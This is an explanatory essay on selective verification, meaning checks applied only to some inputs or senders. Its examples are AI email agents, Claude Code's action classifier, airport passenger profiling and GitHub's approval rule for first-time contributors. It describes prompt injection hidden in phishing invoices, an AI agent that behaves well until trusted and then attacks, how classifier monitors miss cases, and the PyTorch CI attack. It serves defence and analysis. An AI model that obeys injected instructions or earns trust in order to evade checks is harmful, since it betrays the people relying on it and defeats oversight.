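# Selective verification in AI systems: what happens when only some senders and inputs are checked

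## What selective verification is and why systems use it

Selective verification means checking some of the inputs that reach a system, or some of the people and programs that send them, and letting the rest through unchecked. Spam filters do this when they skip mail from approved senders, as do airports when they search a few passengers more closely than the others. AI systems increasingly read messages, run commands and call outside tools in volumes that no staff could review in full, and many now verify selectively too. This saves money and time, but it also gives attackers a reason to find out which inputs go unchecked.

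### An agent that handles a company's email

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can take actions as well as write text. Suppose a company puts one in charge of its email. The agent reads every message, ignores some, drafts replies for an employee to approve, answers others by itself and confirms meetings in the calendar. *Agentic Email* (2026), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, describes people setting up such agents and warns about combining untrusted content, sensitive information and a channel to the outside world, which the programmer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta". An email agent has all three, and any stranger can supply the untrusted content by writing to it. Many password resets also go through email, so an agent that forwards the wrong message could give someone access to other accounts.

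The usual method is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says this works because trusted instructions are not clearly separated from untrusted outside data. When the essay appeared in February 2026, its author had heard of no major breach through agentic email. Attempts followed within the year. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that another firm, Sublime Security, observed on 22 October. The attackers sent invoices for about $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, under the names of their own chief executives or founders, and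 included text for an AI agent that a human reader could not see. Losses from business email fraud had already reached $3 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3).

In one cautious design in the essay, the agent has read-only access and no internet connection, and it writes drafts to a plain text file for a person to review. This removes the outside channel and much of the agent's usefulness. A company that wants the agent to act by itself has to check what comes in and decide how much of it to check.

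### Basic terms

Verification means any check of an input or its sender before a system acts on the input. Examples include screening by a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into harmful and harmless), review by an employee, a fact-check and an identity check. The selection rule determines which inputs the system verifies. Exempt traffic is whatever the rule lets through without full verification, and coverage is the share of all inputs that the system verifies. Trusted status is whatever makes a sender exempt. Suppose a company checks only mail from senders it has not dealt with before, and 95% of its mail comes from known senders. That 95% is exempt traffic, coverage is 5%, and trusted status is having corresponded with the company before.

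Selection rules differ in what they go by:

- A rule by profile checks senders whose traits resemble those of past offenders.
- A rule by newness checks first-time senders and exempts the rest.
- A rule by earlier approval exempts anything that somebody has already approved, such as a tool or a mailing list.
- A rule by status exempts senders for their standing, as when a company waves through its largest client.
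- A rule by suspicion score runs a cheap check on everything and reserves the costly one for inputs that score high.
- A rule by verified identity relaxes the checks for senders who have proved who they are.
- A rule by accumulated reputation keeps a running score of each sender's conduct and checks less as the score rises.

How well a check works is separate from which inputs it is applied to. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that a check catches when it is applied to them, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both for a classifier that reviews the coding agent's actions. The classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from ordinary staff use. It missed 17% of the real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, a recall of 83%, though there were only 52 such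 cases. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, recall was about 94%. Improving one figure tends to worsen the other. The classifier's quick first stage, on its own, missed only 6.6% of the 52 cases but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions.

### What checking costs

If the company receives one million messages a day and a check costs one cent, checking everything costs $10,000 a day. Checking only the 5% that come from new senders costs $500 a day, which saves almost $3.5 million a year.

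Checking an email costs about one cent if a strong model does it, and far less if a specialised filter does. On the mid-2026 price list of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock*, a service that rents out AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5.50 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $33 per million that it writes. An email and its instructions might come to 1,000 tokens and a short reasoned verdict to 150, for a total of almost exactly one cent. AWS's filter for prompt attacks costs $0.08 per thousand blocks of text, each of up to 1,000 characters, so checking a million emails of 2,500 characters would cost $240. Google Cloud's *Model Armor* charges $0.10 per million tokens beyond a free allowance, so checking the same emails would cost around $60. A company could therefore filter all its mail for less than it would cost to have a strong model read only the mail from new senders. The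 financial case for exemptions depends on checks being expensive, and the most expensive check is human review. At ten seconds a message, reading a million messages takes about 2,800 hours.

Even an inexpensive check adds delay. A two-second wait hardly matters for one email, but an agent that waits two seconds at each of 200 sequential steps loses nearly seven minutes. Anthropic gives avoiding delay in routine work as a reason for letting Claude Code in auto mode edit files inside the user's project without calling the classifier. The user can still inspect those edits afterwards through version control. Shell commands and web requests do go to the classifier.

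Checking more messages also produces more false alarms. As a favorable case for selective verification, suppose that 1,000 of the day's million messages are attacks, that 900 of these come from new senders, and that the check has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. (The false positive rate comes from coding, and the rate for email could be higher or lower.) Checking everything catches 900 attacks and holds up about 4,000 harmless messages. Checking only new senders catches 810 attacks and holds up about 200 harmless messages. The selective policy misses 90 more attacks a day, but it avoids 3,800 false alarms and saves $9,500 in fees. About four in five of its alarms are real, compared with fewer than one in five when everything is checked.

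Human checkers also catch a smaller share of problems as their workload grows. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the organisers replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own at stake and the company was making the case for its own product, so the results probably overstate the classifier's advantage somewhat. The decline over a session does not depend on that comparison, and it is a reason to use human review sparingly.

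People who face too many checks also create their own exemptions. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Auto mode does not apply the broadest rules, because they would let commands skip the classifier.

### How much a selective policy catches

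Let *r* be the recall of the check, and let *a* be the share of all attacks that arrive in exempt traffic. If the system never checks exempt traffic, it misses all of that share. It catches a fraction *r* of the remaining 1 − *a*, so

share of attacks caught = *r*(1 − *a*).

With *r* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.1 the result is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, which matches the 810 attacks in 1,000 above.

| Share of attacks in exempt traffic (*a*) | Caught with recall 0.9 | Caught with recall 0.99 |
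|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 89.1% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 49.5% |
| 0.95 | 4.5% | 4.95% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The formula does not include coverage, the share of messages checked. The company checks one message in twenty and still stops four attacks in five because attacks cluster among new senders. If attacks were spread across senders in the same proportions as other mail, *a* would be 0.95 and the same policy would stop fewer than one in twenty.

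An adaptive attacker, who learns or guesses the selection rule and changes behaviour to suit it, raises *a*. Once every attack travels in exempt traffic, the company catches none, however good its classifier is. It might not notice, because its recall on the mail it does check would stay at 90%, and the fall in the number of attacks caught would look much like attackers giving up. Nobody observes *a* directly, since unchecked messages produce no verdicts, and the company learns of a missed attack only when the damage comes to light. The same problem arises in AI research. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) describes an algorithm that decides when a light check of a language model's answer is enough and when to run a more resource-intensive one. The algorithm can adjust its thresholds only in rounds where the more intensive check has run, so it sometimes runs that check at random. The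 company could do the same with mail from its trusted senders.

A measured catch rate of 81% thus reflects where attackers were during the measurement. European payment fraud illustrates how such a figure can become outdated. The banking regulator EBA (2025), reporting jointly with the European Central Bank, found that strong customer authentication, which requires payers to prove their identity by at least two independent means, remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to stop. Other kinds are growing, above all the manipulation of payers, in which the customer passes the identity check and sends the money to a fraudster. Fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024 but held steady at around 0.002% of the value of all payments, so the shift has not overwhelmed the system.

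How far *a* moves depends on how hard it is for an attacker to gain trusted status and how much that status is worth. A bulk spammer will not spend three weeks on friendly correspondence with each target, but someone trying to get an $88,000 invoice paid may well do so. A rule that checks only new senders will therefore tend to stop low-effort attacks and miss carefully prepared ones, which are likely to cause larger losses.

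### Three ways into exempt traffic

An attacker can earn trusted status, take over someone else's, or benefit from a rule that misclassifies the attacker from the start.

In a trust-building attack, a sender behaves well until it earns an exemption from checks, then uses the exemption to do harm. Against a rule that checks only first-time senders, one harmless message may be enough. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026), a theoretical work on reputation, describes a slower version with two thresholds. The sender tells the truth until its credibility reaches the upper threshold, deceives until its credibility drops below the lower one, then tells the truth again to rebuild it. Between the thresholds, the sender keeps doing what it was already doing, so one sender may be telling the truth while another with the same score is deceiving.

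*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tests the idea on networks of AI agents that give one another trust scores during a warm-up period. An attacking agent answered correctly throughout the warm-up and then began attacking. Its attacks succeeded at rates between 61% and 95%, depending on the model, well above the rates in networks without trust scores. The flaw was that the scores were frozen after the warm-up. When the scores were updated occasionally after that, two of the four models did better than they had without trust scores, and the other two recovered only partly.

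An attacker who takes over a trusted account does not have to spend time building a reputation, because the real owner has already done so. In a campaign against energy companies that Microsoft reported in January 2026, the first phishing email came from a trusted organisation's address, which the attackers had probably compromised beforehand. Technical checks on a message's origin are little help against such attacks, because the message does come from the account it names.

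Misclassification happens when a rule mistakenly treats an attacker with no trusted status as trusted. Practical 365's *The Hidden Caveat of Safe Senders* describes a chief executive who received a blatant phishing email under the company's own domain name. The message failed SPF and DKIM, two standard tests of whether mail comes from the domain it claims, but it still reached the inbox because the executive had once added the company's marketing address to a safe sender list after a genuine message landed in spam. The October invoice campaign included fabricated reply chains, and an agent would make the same sort of mistake if it took a quoted conversation as proof that the sender was a known contact.

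Microsoft's *Create safe sender lists in EOP*, guidance for administrators of its email filtering, tells them never to exempt a sender by domain name alone and to require proof that the domain is genuine. This deals with impostors, but not with hijacked accounts or patient fraudsters writing from genuine addresses. Only checking the message itself covers all three, and the guidance also advises letting the filters examine every message because a trusted sender "can still be compromised". Microsoft's *Secure by default* takes part of the choice away from customers. The company concluded that its safe sender lists were too broad and did more harm than good, and it now quarantines malware and high-confidence phishing even from listed senders. Listed senders can still get ordinary spam past the filters, as well as phishing that the filters are less sure about.

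## Airport passenger profiling and the case for random searches

Airport security is a well-studied case of selective verification, in which the inputs are passengers and the expensive check is a thorough search. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening (CAPS) system, which chose passengers for extra checks by profile. A White House commission had proposed the idea two years earlier, expecting that such a system could use existing computer records to separate the large majority of passengers, who posed little or no risk, from a small minority who deserved more attention. The commission also wanted the system to pick some people at random, to avoid singling out any one group.

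The government kept the details secret, so Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, pieced together an account from news reports, interviews with airport staff and official documents. At check-in the software compared a passenger's ticket-buying history with a profile of past terrorist activity and calculated a threat index. It flagged the highest scorers on each flight, somewhere between 3% and 8% of passengers, along with a few others at random. Before the September 2001 attacks, a flag affected only the passenger's checked luggage, which went through costly explosives detectors. Afterwards the FAA extended the checks to flagged passengers themselves, and staff could unpack their hand luggage, question them or carry out a body search.

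### How a group can find its exempt members

Passengers did not know the profile, but they knew whether staff had taken them aside. Chakrabarti and Strauss argued that a terrorist group could exploit this by sending members on harmless trips, then assigning the attack to someone whom staff had not taken aside. Unlike a fraudster who earns an exemption through patient correspondence, this traveller is exempt from the start, and the group uses the trips only to find that out.

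In their model a passenger gets either a basic check, which catches an armed attacker 25% of the time, or a thorough search, which does so 75% of the time. There are enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If they choose that 8% at random, the chance of catching an attacker is 0.75 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92, or 29%. CAPS spends the same effort differently, picking 2% of passengers at random and the 6% with the highest scores. If *c* is the probability that the profile flags the attacker, then

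chance of catching the attacker = 0.75(0.02 + *c*) + 0.25(0.98 − *c*) = 0.26 + 0.5*c*.

The profile beats random picking whenever *c* is above 6%, the share of passengers that it selects. CAPS has a 51% chance of catching an attacker whom the profile flags half the time. The chance falls to 26% for an attacker whom it never flags, three points worse than random picking. Chakrabarti and Strauss chose the 25% and 75% detection rates arbitrarily, and the size of the loss depends on them, but the 6% threshold is the same for any pair of rates in which the thorough search works better than the basic check.

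One trip without a flag is weak evidence that a recruit will avoid being flagged on the next, because the cut-off depends on who else is on the flight. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated how many trips a group would need. They drew threat scores from bell curves with a standard deviation of 20 points. Under a moderately good profile, terrorists averaged 50 out of 100 and other passengers 30; under a very good one, the averages were 70 and 20. Each trip put a recruit among 75 other passengers, and the group replaced any recruit the system flagged. They simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile and number of trips. Once the group required four trips without a flag, CAPS caught fewer attackers than random selection did, and at six trips the threat index was useless.

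The quality of the profile made little difference, because a better profile only means the group has to try more recruits. Even under the very good profile, about one recruit in six would score below a typical cut-off, so a group of ten would probably include at least one such recruit.

All this requires a person's score to stay much the same between trips. Chakrabarti and Strauss presumed that it would, because the Justice Department reviewed the profile only periodically. A score that depended heavily on the route or the type of ticket would vary more, and a clean record would then predict less. They also assumed that terrorist groups have the patience and the variety of members to test the system, and cited *Newsweek*'s report that the September 11 hijackers had rehearsed on the same flights they later attacked. In their abstract, they call CAPS less secure than random searches without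 qualification, but their model supports this only for groups that test the system first. Against anyone else the profile helps, and it can gain far more than the three points it loses to a prepared group.

Chakrabarti and Strauss recommended hiding from passengers, where possible, whether they had been flagged, for instance by putting flagged passengers' checked bags through a better scanner out of their sight. They put more weight on improving the check that everybody gets. Raising its catch rate from 25% to 40%, with random selection for the thorough searches, increases the overall catch rate from 29% to 42.8%. A bag check is also harder for attackers to test in advance than the profile, since they can only find out whether staff would notice a weapon by carrying one. Their example was Ahmed Ressam, who set out in December 1999 to bomb Los Angeles airport. A background check at the Canadian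 end of a ferry crossing cleared him under a false name. On the American side, a customs officer noticed his nervous answers to routine questions, and a search of his car found the explosives.

### The square-root rule

In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), Press made a separate case against heavy profiling. He assumed that the profile is accurate and that the offender does nothing to evade it, and considered only how heavily a screener should rely on the profile.

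Suppose there is one offender among *N* people, and person *i* is the offender with probability *p*ᵢ. At each draw the screener picks person *i* with probability *q*ᵢ, and a search always recognises the offender. The screener keeps no record of past searches, so the same innocent person can come up again and again. If the offender is person *i*, finding them takes 1/*q*ᵢ draws on average, just as rolling a six takes six throws of a die on average. Nobody knows who the offender is, so the screener has to average over everyone:

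expected number of searches = Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ.

If the screener picks people uniformly, every *q*ᵢ is 1/*N*, and the sum is *N* because the *p*ᵢ add up to 1. If the screener instead picks people in proportion to their probability of being the offender, *q*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, so each of the *N* terms is 1 and the sum is again *N*. Picking this way is the most obvious use of a profile, but it saves no searches on average compared with uniform picking, even if the profile is perfectly accurate.

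Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, give a short proof of the best choice. It uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which (Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ)² is never more than Σ *a*ᵢ² times Σ *b*ᵢ². Setting *a*ᵢ = √(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ) and *b*ᵢ = √*q*ᵢ gives

(Σ √*p*ᵢ)² ≤ (Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)(Σ *q*ᵢ) = Σ *p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ,

because the *q*ᵢ add up to 1. The left side does not depend on how the screener picks, so no rule can need fewer searches than that. The two sides are equal only when *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are in proportion, which means that *q*ᵢ is proportional to √*p*ᵢ.

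If ten of 100 people equally share half the probability of being the offender, and the other ninety equally share the rest, each of the ten is nine times as likely to be the offender as each of the ninety. Under the square-root rule, each of the ten is therefore searched three times as often, and together they receive a quarter of all searches. Finding the offender takes 40 searches on average if he is among the ten and 120 if he is among the ninety. These cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 80. Picking people in proportion to their probability gives the ten half of all searches. The averages are then 20 searches for an offender among the ten and 180 for one among the ninety, or 100 overall, the same as with uniform picking.

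Press explained the result in an interview for *Traditional Profiling Ineffective, Study Says* (2009), an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals. He said that heavy profiling wastes effort on searching the same innocent people repeatedly and gives "sanctuary" to a terrorist who does not fit the profile. Press also doubted that any real profile could identify people more than about ten times as likely as average to be terrorists. The square root of ten is roughly three, so such people would be searched only about three times as often as average. Press questioned whether that modest difference justified the social harm, particularly if the profile used race or nationality. The law professor John Banzhaf drew the opposite conclusion, that even a rough estimate of risk would make searches more efficient. Barry Steinhardt of the American Civil Liberties Union replied that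 nobody had shown terrorism to be more prevalent in one race than in others.

The rule changes a little when searches can miss the offender. If a search recognises person *i* as the offender with probability *s*ᵢ, Hoogstrate and Klaassen show that *q*ᵢ should be proportional to √(*p*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ), so the screener should spend more effort on people for whom the search works badly. If *s*ᵢ is 90% for everyone, the proportions stay the same and the 80 searches in the example become about 89.

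### When each rule works best

Much of the waste that Press identified comes from the screener's lack of memory. In the same example, a screener who worked down a list, searching the ten most likely people first and never repeating anyone, would need 30.5 searches on average. Even random picking without repeats would need 50.5, compared with 80 for the best memoryless rule. But memory helps only if a search would expose the offender on any day. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, a terrorist who travels unarmed passes every search, and a screener who then crossed that person off the list would exempt them from later searches.

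Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that Press had minimised the wrong quantity, the number of searches until detection. Minimising that number makes sense if the offender keeps coming back and staff can make the arrest later, but someone who boards with a bomb has to be stopped on that trip. If staff have one chance and can make *M* searches, the best rule is to search the *M* people most likely to be the attacker. In Meng's example, with 880 passengers and 220 searches, the attacker escapes 75% of the time under uniform random selection, 33.75% under the square-root rule and 15% if staff search the top-ranked 220. If the offender has to pass through security many times, the rule that minimises the chance of escape moves towards uniform random selection.

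A reader had raised the same objection in the comments on *Racial Profiling No Better than Random Screening*, where the security technologist Schneier reported Press's result in February 2009. Another reader answered that intelligent attackers would make dry runs. The first reader replied that dry runs cost money, which limits what a group can attempt.

The 100-person example shows how much the ranking of the rules depends on what the offender does. Suppose staff can search ten of the 100 people on each trip. In the last column, the offender's group has learned whom staff search least and sends that person.

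| How staff pick | Average searches to find an offender who keeps returning | Caught on a single trip, offender does not adapt | Caught on a single trip, group has learned the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| By square root | 80 | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| In proportion to probability | 100 | 27.8% | 5.6% |
| The ten likeliest only | No finite average | 50% | 0% |

The square-root rule does best by Press's criterion, and searching the ten people most likely to be terrorists does best by Meng's. Uniform picking does best in the last column because, with ten searches among 100 people, it gives everyone a 10% chance of being searched, and any rule that searches somebody more often must search somebody else less. Meng acknowledged that terrorists might game any non-uniform rule but left this out of the calculation.

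Picking in proportion to probability mixes profiling with random searches, with five searches for the ten people with the highest probabilities and five for the other ninety. It does moderately well in both of the single-trip columns. If the screener knew what share of offenders had learned the rule, a mix would never be the best choice in this example. Searching only the top ten would catch the most offenders if that share were below 80%, and uniform picking would if it were above 80%. But no screener knows the share, and a strict profile gives groups more reason to learn the rule. The case for adding random searches to a profile is that they limit the damage when the screener has guessed the share wrong.

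Random selection also has to be random in practice. Schneier (2013), in *TSA Considering Implementing Randomized Security*, welcomed a plan by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) for machines that would randomly assign passengers to checkpoint lines, arguing that this method is free of bias and that nobody can game it. Some readers doubted that staff would leave the machines alone. One who flew from Canada almost every week had noticed that nearly everyone got "random" extra screening when queues were short, but far fewer people did when queues were long. An attacker can use the length of the queue to predict the chance of being screened. Random checks may also deter less than universal ones. In experiments described in *Increasing the deterrence of airport security checks by managing expectations through communication*, participants thought smuggling was easier when staff checked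 only a random sample.

### Trusted travellers

A profile adds checks for people who look risky, whereas a trusted-traveller scheme removes checks from people the authorities consider safe. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011), a study from the research institute RAND, modelled such a scheme on the assumption that terrorists would try to exploit it. They might apply for membership themselves, trick or coerce a member into carrying a weapon, or recruit an existing member.

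In the model, the probability of detecting an attacker is 1 − e⁻ʳ, where *r* is the effort that staff spend on each traveller, so each further unit of effort adds less than the one before. Suppose screening catches 60% of attackers, and then half of all travellers join the scheme and receive half as much screening, while staff spend the time they save on everyone else. Detection falls to about 37% in the trusted line and rises to about 75% in the ordinary one. Here the scheme improves security as long as fewer than about 39% of attackers get into the trusted line.

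Jackson and colleagues considered a background check that rejects 70% of terrorist applicants. If every terrorist applied, 30% would gain trusted status, and overall detection would still be about 63%, slightly better than before. If the check rejected only half, detection would fall to about 56%. No background check detects coercion of an honest member, so Jackson and colleagues kept screening in the trusted line to at least a quarter of its normal intensity. They suggested that staff could also vary that screening at random.

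According to RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012), screening some passengers less can improve security even if some attackers get into that group, but only if staff use the effort saved to screen everyone else better.

The TSA launched its own scheme, PreCheck, in October 2011. Members keep their shoes on and leave laptops and liquids in their bags. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2014), an audit for the US Congress, reports that the scheme at first covered groups the TSA considered low-risk, including frequent fliers who opted in and people whom the government had already vetted. In October 2013 the TSA began scoring all passengers automatically and offering expedited screening to some who had never applied. The number who received it rose from about 2 million in September to 7.6 million in October, partly because the scheme expanded to more airports.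 The share of all passengers who received any kind of expedited screening rose from 9.6% in September 2013 to 50% in November 2014, according to ASIS's *PreCheck Problems* (2015).

Part of the growth came from a practice called Managed Inclusion, which filled underused PreCheck lanes with ordinary passengers. Staff chose them partly at random, watched them for suspicious behaviour and used dogs or swabs to look for traces of explosives. Random selection here led to less screening, whereas in CAPS it led to more. GAO reported that the TSA had tested the individual layers and judged each effective, but had not tested the process as a whole, so the audit could not establish whether the whole process was effective. The agency planned to start testing it in October 2014 but could not give the auditors a plan showing where, when or how.

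The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Granting Expedited Screening through TSA Pre® Improperly* (2015) concerns a traveller who received PreCheck through automatic risk scoring for a flight in June 2014. The traveller was a former member of a domestic terrorist group, with convictions for murder and explosives offences. Those convictions would have ruled out PreCheck membership, but the traveller had never applied for it. An officer at the checkpoint recognised the traveller from media coverage and told a supervisor, who said to let the traveller through.

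The inspector general recommended limiting PreCheck to known members of trusted groups. The TSA refused, arguing that intelligence and law enforcement agencies would have put the traveller on a watchlist if they had seen an elevated risk. The inspector general replied that absence from a watchlist does not make a person low-risk. In its defence, the TSA also cited extra measures in PreCheck lanes, including dogs and random hand swabs.

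Oversight bodies have since disagreed about the scheme. Biometric Update's *Dueling memos over how TSA is operating PreCheck biometric travel program* reports that the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower complaints, accused the TSA of "gross mismanagement" after an inspector general backed the agency. TSA (2022) responded that it repeatedly vets members for terrorist links and disqualifying crimes, and that its software randomly excludes a small, unspecified percentage of eligible travellers from expedited screening. If that percentage were 2%, and the catch rates were those that Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed, the exclusions would raise the chance of catching an attacker with trusted status by one percentage point.

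## GitHub's approval rule for first-time contributors

In April 2021, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, adopted a much simpler selection rule than airport profiling, which weighs many facts about a passenger. By default, a person needs approval before a project's automated tests will run their code, until the project has accepted one contribution from them.

### Why a stranger's code is risky to test

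Anyone can propose a change to a public project on GitHub by copying the project, editing the copy (called a fork) and sending a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to merge the edit into the original. Many projects use GitHub Actions to test pull requests automatically before a maintainer reads them. GitHub Actions runs a workflow, a scripted series of steps such as building and testing the program, whenever a chosen event occurs. GitHub supplies the computers that run workflows free to public projects, but some projects connect their own machines, called self-hosted runners.

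Testing a program means running it, so anyone who sends a pull request may be able to run their own code on someone else's computer. That code can use up computing time. It may also find the access keys the project uses to publish its software, which an attacker could use to add malicious code to a program that other people install. GitHub reduces the risk of theft by giving ordinary workflows from forks read-only access and withholding the project's secrets. Self-hosted runners weaken this protection because code from one job may leave something behind that affects the next.

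GitHub Actions runs too many jobs for people to review them all by hand. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, reports that it has reached 71 million jobs a day. Public projects alone used 11.5 billion minutes in 2025, enough to keep about 22,000 machines running all year.

### The rule and its settings

In 2021, as cryptocurrency prices rose, people sent pull requests whose only purpose was to mine cryptocurrency on a project's free computing allowance. GitHub sometimes made the problem worse by blocking the project's account for the abuse. GitHub (2021) announced that it would instead act against the account that hosted the fork. It also began to require approval from someone with write access to the project before any workflow ran for a first-time contributor.

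Each approval covered a single commit (one saved version of the change), so any update needed a new approval. A newcomer therefore could not get harmless code approved and then replace it with other code under the same approval. That can happen with AI tools that users approve only once. The rule applied by default, and at first projects could not opt out.

GitHub called the rule "a good balance" between manual approval and automation. In remarks quoted by TechBeacon, Nat Friedman, its chief executive at the time, said miners took up engineers' time as well as computing power because they kept finding ways around each new defence. But he also saw good reasons to test outsiders' code without asking maintainers to judge every contribution first.

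Maintainers on the mailing list of SciPy, a scientific computing library, disagreed about the burden. Ilhan Polat wrote that approving every first-time contributor's request was tiring for large, active projects. Gommers (2021), in *GitHub actions restrictions*, replied that it was "a very small price to pay" for free testing. Travis CI, a rival service, had responded to the same abuse by withdrawing almost all its support for open-source projects, which caused months of trouble.

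Polat also passed on a proposal to require approval only when a pull request touched sensitive files, such as scripts or the workflows themselves. This rule would have selected pull requests by content instead of by sender. Polat doubted that it would be enough, with good reason, since a test run also executes the project's ordinary code, where an attacker could put something harmful.

In July 2021, GitHub responded to feedback by adding more settings. Its current documentation lists three:

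| Approval required for | Who needs approval | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| First-time contributors who are new to GitHub | People who are new to GitHub and have never had a change merged into the project | Anyone with an older account, and anyone who has had a change merged |
| First-time contributors (the default) | Anyone who has never had a change merged into the project | Anyone who has had at least one change merged |
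| All external contributors | Everyone outside the project and the organisation that owns it | The project's owner and members, and members of the organisation |

The loosest setting exempts people who have never contributed to the project from approval, as long as their accounts are not new. The default exempts people once the project has accepted one change from them. The strictest setting exempts only members of the project or its organisation, regardless of past contributions.

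### The PyTorch finding

In January 2024 two security researchers, Adnan Khan and John Stawinski, disclosed that correcting a typo had been enough to satisfy the default on PyTorch, a framework used to build many AI models. Once PyTorch accepted the correction, they counted as contributors, and workflows on their later pull requests ran without anyone's approval (Willison, 2024, *How We Executed a Critical Supply Chain Attack on PyTorch*).

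PyTorch ran some of those workflows on self-hosted runners, which the researchers used to reach the project's secrets. According to SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks Could Have Led to PyTorch Supply Chain*, these included GitHub access tokens and several sets of keys to PyTorch's cloud storage. The tokens gave access to more than 93 of the organisation's repositories (project folders), many of them private, and administrative control over several. An attacker could have published malicious releases of PyTorch and possibly altered its main code.

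The researchers reported the problem to Meta in August 2023 and received a $5,000 bounty. Khan had already used the same method against one of GitHub's own repositories, earning a $20,000 reward. Together, the researchers identified thousands of other repositories vulnerable to the same attack.

The attacker needed only one harmless typo fix to build trust. The maintainer had checked that fix properly before accepting it, but the mistake was to treat the result as evidence about whatever the same person sent next. GitHub's rule was based on a sender's history, while the danger depended on what the new code would do.

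A contributor's newness is a better guide to risk when the threat is cryptomining. A miner gains little computing time from each project and needs many projects to make money, so waiting for a maintainer at each one to accept a contribution would take away much of the profit. GitHub says in its documentation that the approval settings are meant to limit unexpected use of computing resources on its own machines. It warns projects with self-hosted runners to take further precautions whichever setting they choose. At PyTorch, trusted status had become far more valuable but no harder to get. The same typo correction that would have let a miner use some free computing time led to keys for publishing software used across the AI industry.

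In an August 2021 copy of its documentation, GitHub described abusive workflows from forks as "an annoyance for maintainers" and gave no warning about small contributions. The current version keeps that phrase but adds that a malicious user could earn an exemption by getting "a simple typo or other innocuous change accepted". A commit merged as part of someone else's pull request also counts. GitHub has kept the default despite adding this warning.

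### What a stricter setting would cost

Khan and Stawinski recommended requiring approval for all outside collaborators and running jobs on isolated machines that are discarded after each job. PyTorch kept exempting earlier contributors and added other controls instead. It had about 3,500 contributors at the time, so the stricter setting would have again required approval for many people whose work the maintainers already knew.

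Willison suggested making it clearer when a maintainer's decision gives someone future access, with a separate button to "approve this time only". Under GitHub's rules, contributors become exempt when a maintainer merges their change, not when a maintainer approves a test run. The choice would therefore belong at the merge button, where a maintainer could accept a spelling correction without exempting its author from later checks.

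GitHub does not appear to have published figures on how long maintainers spend on approvals or how many projects keep the default. The thousands of vulnerable repositories suggest that permissive settings are common, at least among projects with their own machines. Old settings also tend to persist. Houwing notes that in 2023 GitHub made workflow access tokens read-only by default, but only for new organisations and repositories. Existing ones had to opt in.

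Suppose, for illustration, that a project receives 500 pull requests a month from outsiders, 50 of them from first-time contributors, and that each goes through three versions that take two minutes apiece to inspect. Maintainers would spend five hours a month on inspection under the default rule, and 50 hours if they required approval for all outsiders. They would spend some of this time reading the code anyway, but they would have to read it before the tests ran, even when the tests would have shown it to be broken. Contributors would also wait longer for results, and GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days, according to its *Approving workflow runs from forks*.

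A heavier workload may also make the reviews worse, as it did for the testers in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose the maintainers catch 80% of malicious pull requests when they review 50 a month under the default setting, but 60% when they review 500 under the strict one. If *a* is the share of attacks that come from people who already have a merged change, the default catches 0.8(1 − *a*) of all attacks and the strict setting catches 0.6. The strict setting catches more only when *a* exceeds a quarter. A small project that attracts mostly miners might do better with the default. A careful attacker targeting PyTorch would have had good reason to get a typo fix merged first, and the default would then have missed the attack.

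Approval also works only if the maintainer looks in the right place. GitHub asks approvers to inspect the changed files and to watch especially for workflow changes. In December 2024, attackers got into the build process of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library, through a pull request whose harmful text was in its branch name (a branch is the line of development a pull request comes from). Houwing reports that four releases containing a cryptominer reached the public.

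### A trigger that skips approval

Some workflows run on outsiders' pull requests whatever the approval setting. Ordinary workflows from forks have read-only access, so they cannot do routine chores such as labelling a pull request. In 2020 GitHub added the `pull_request_target` trigger for this purpose. It runs the project's own version of the workflow with access to the project's secrets. GitHub considers that version trusted, so the approval settings do not apply. If a project writes such a workflow to fetch and run the outsider's code, that code runs with the same access, even though nobody has examined it.

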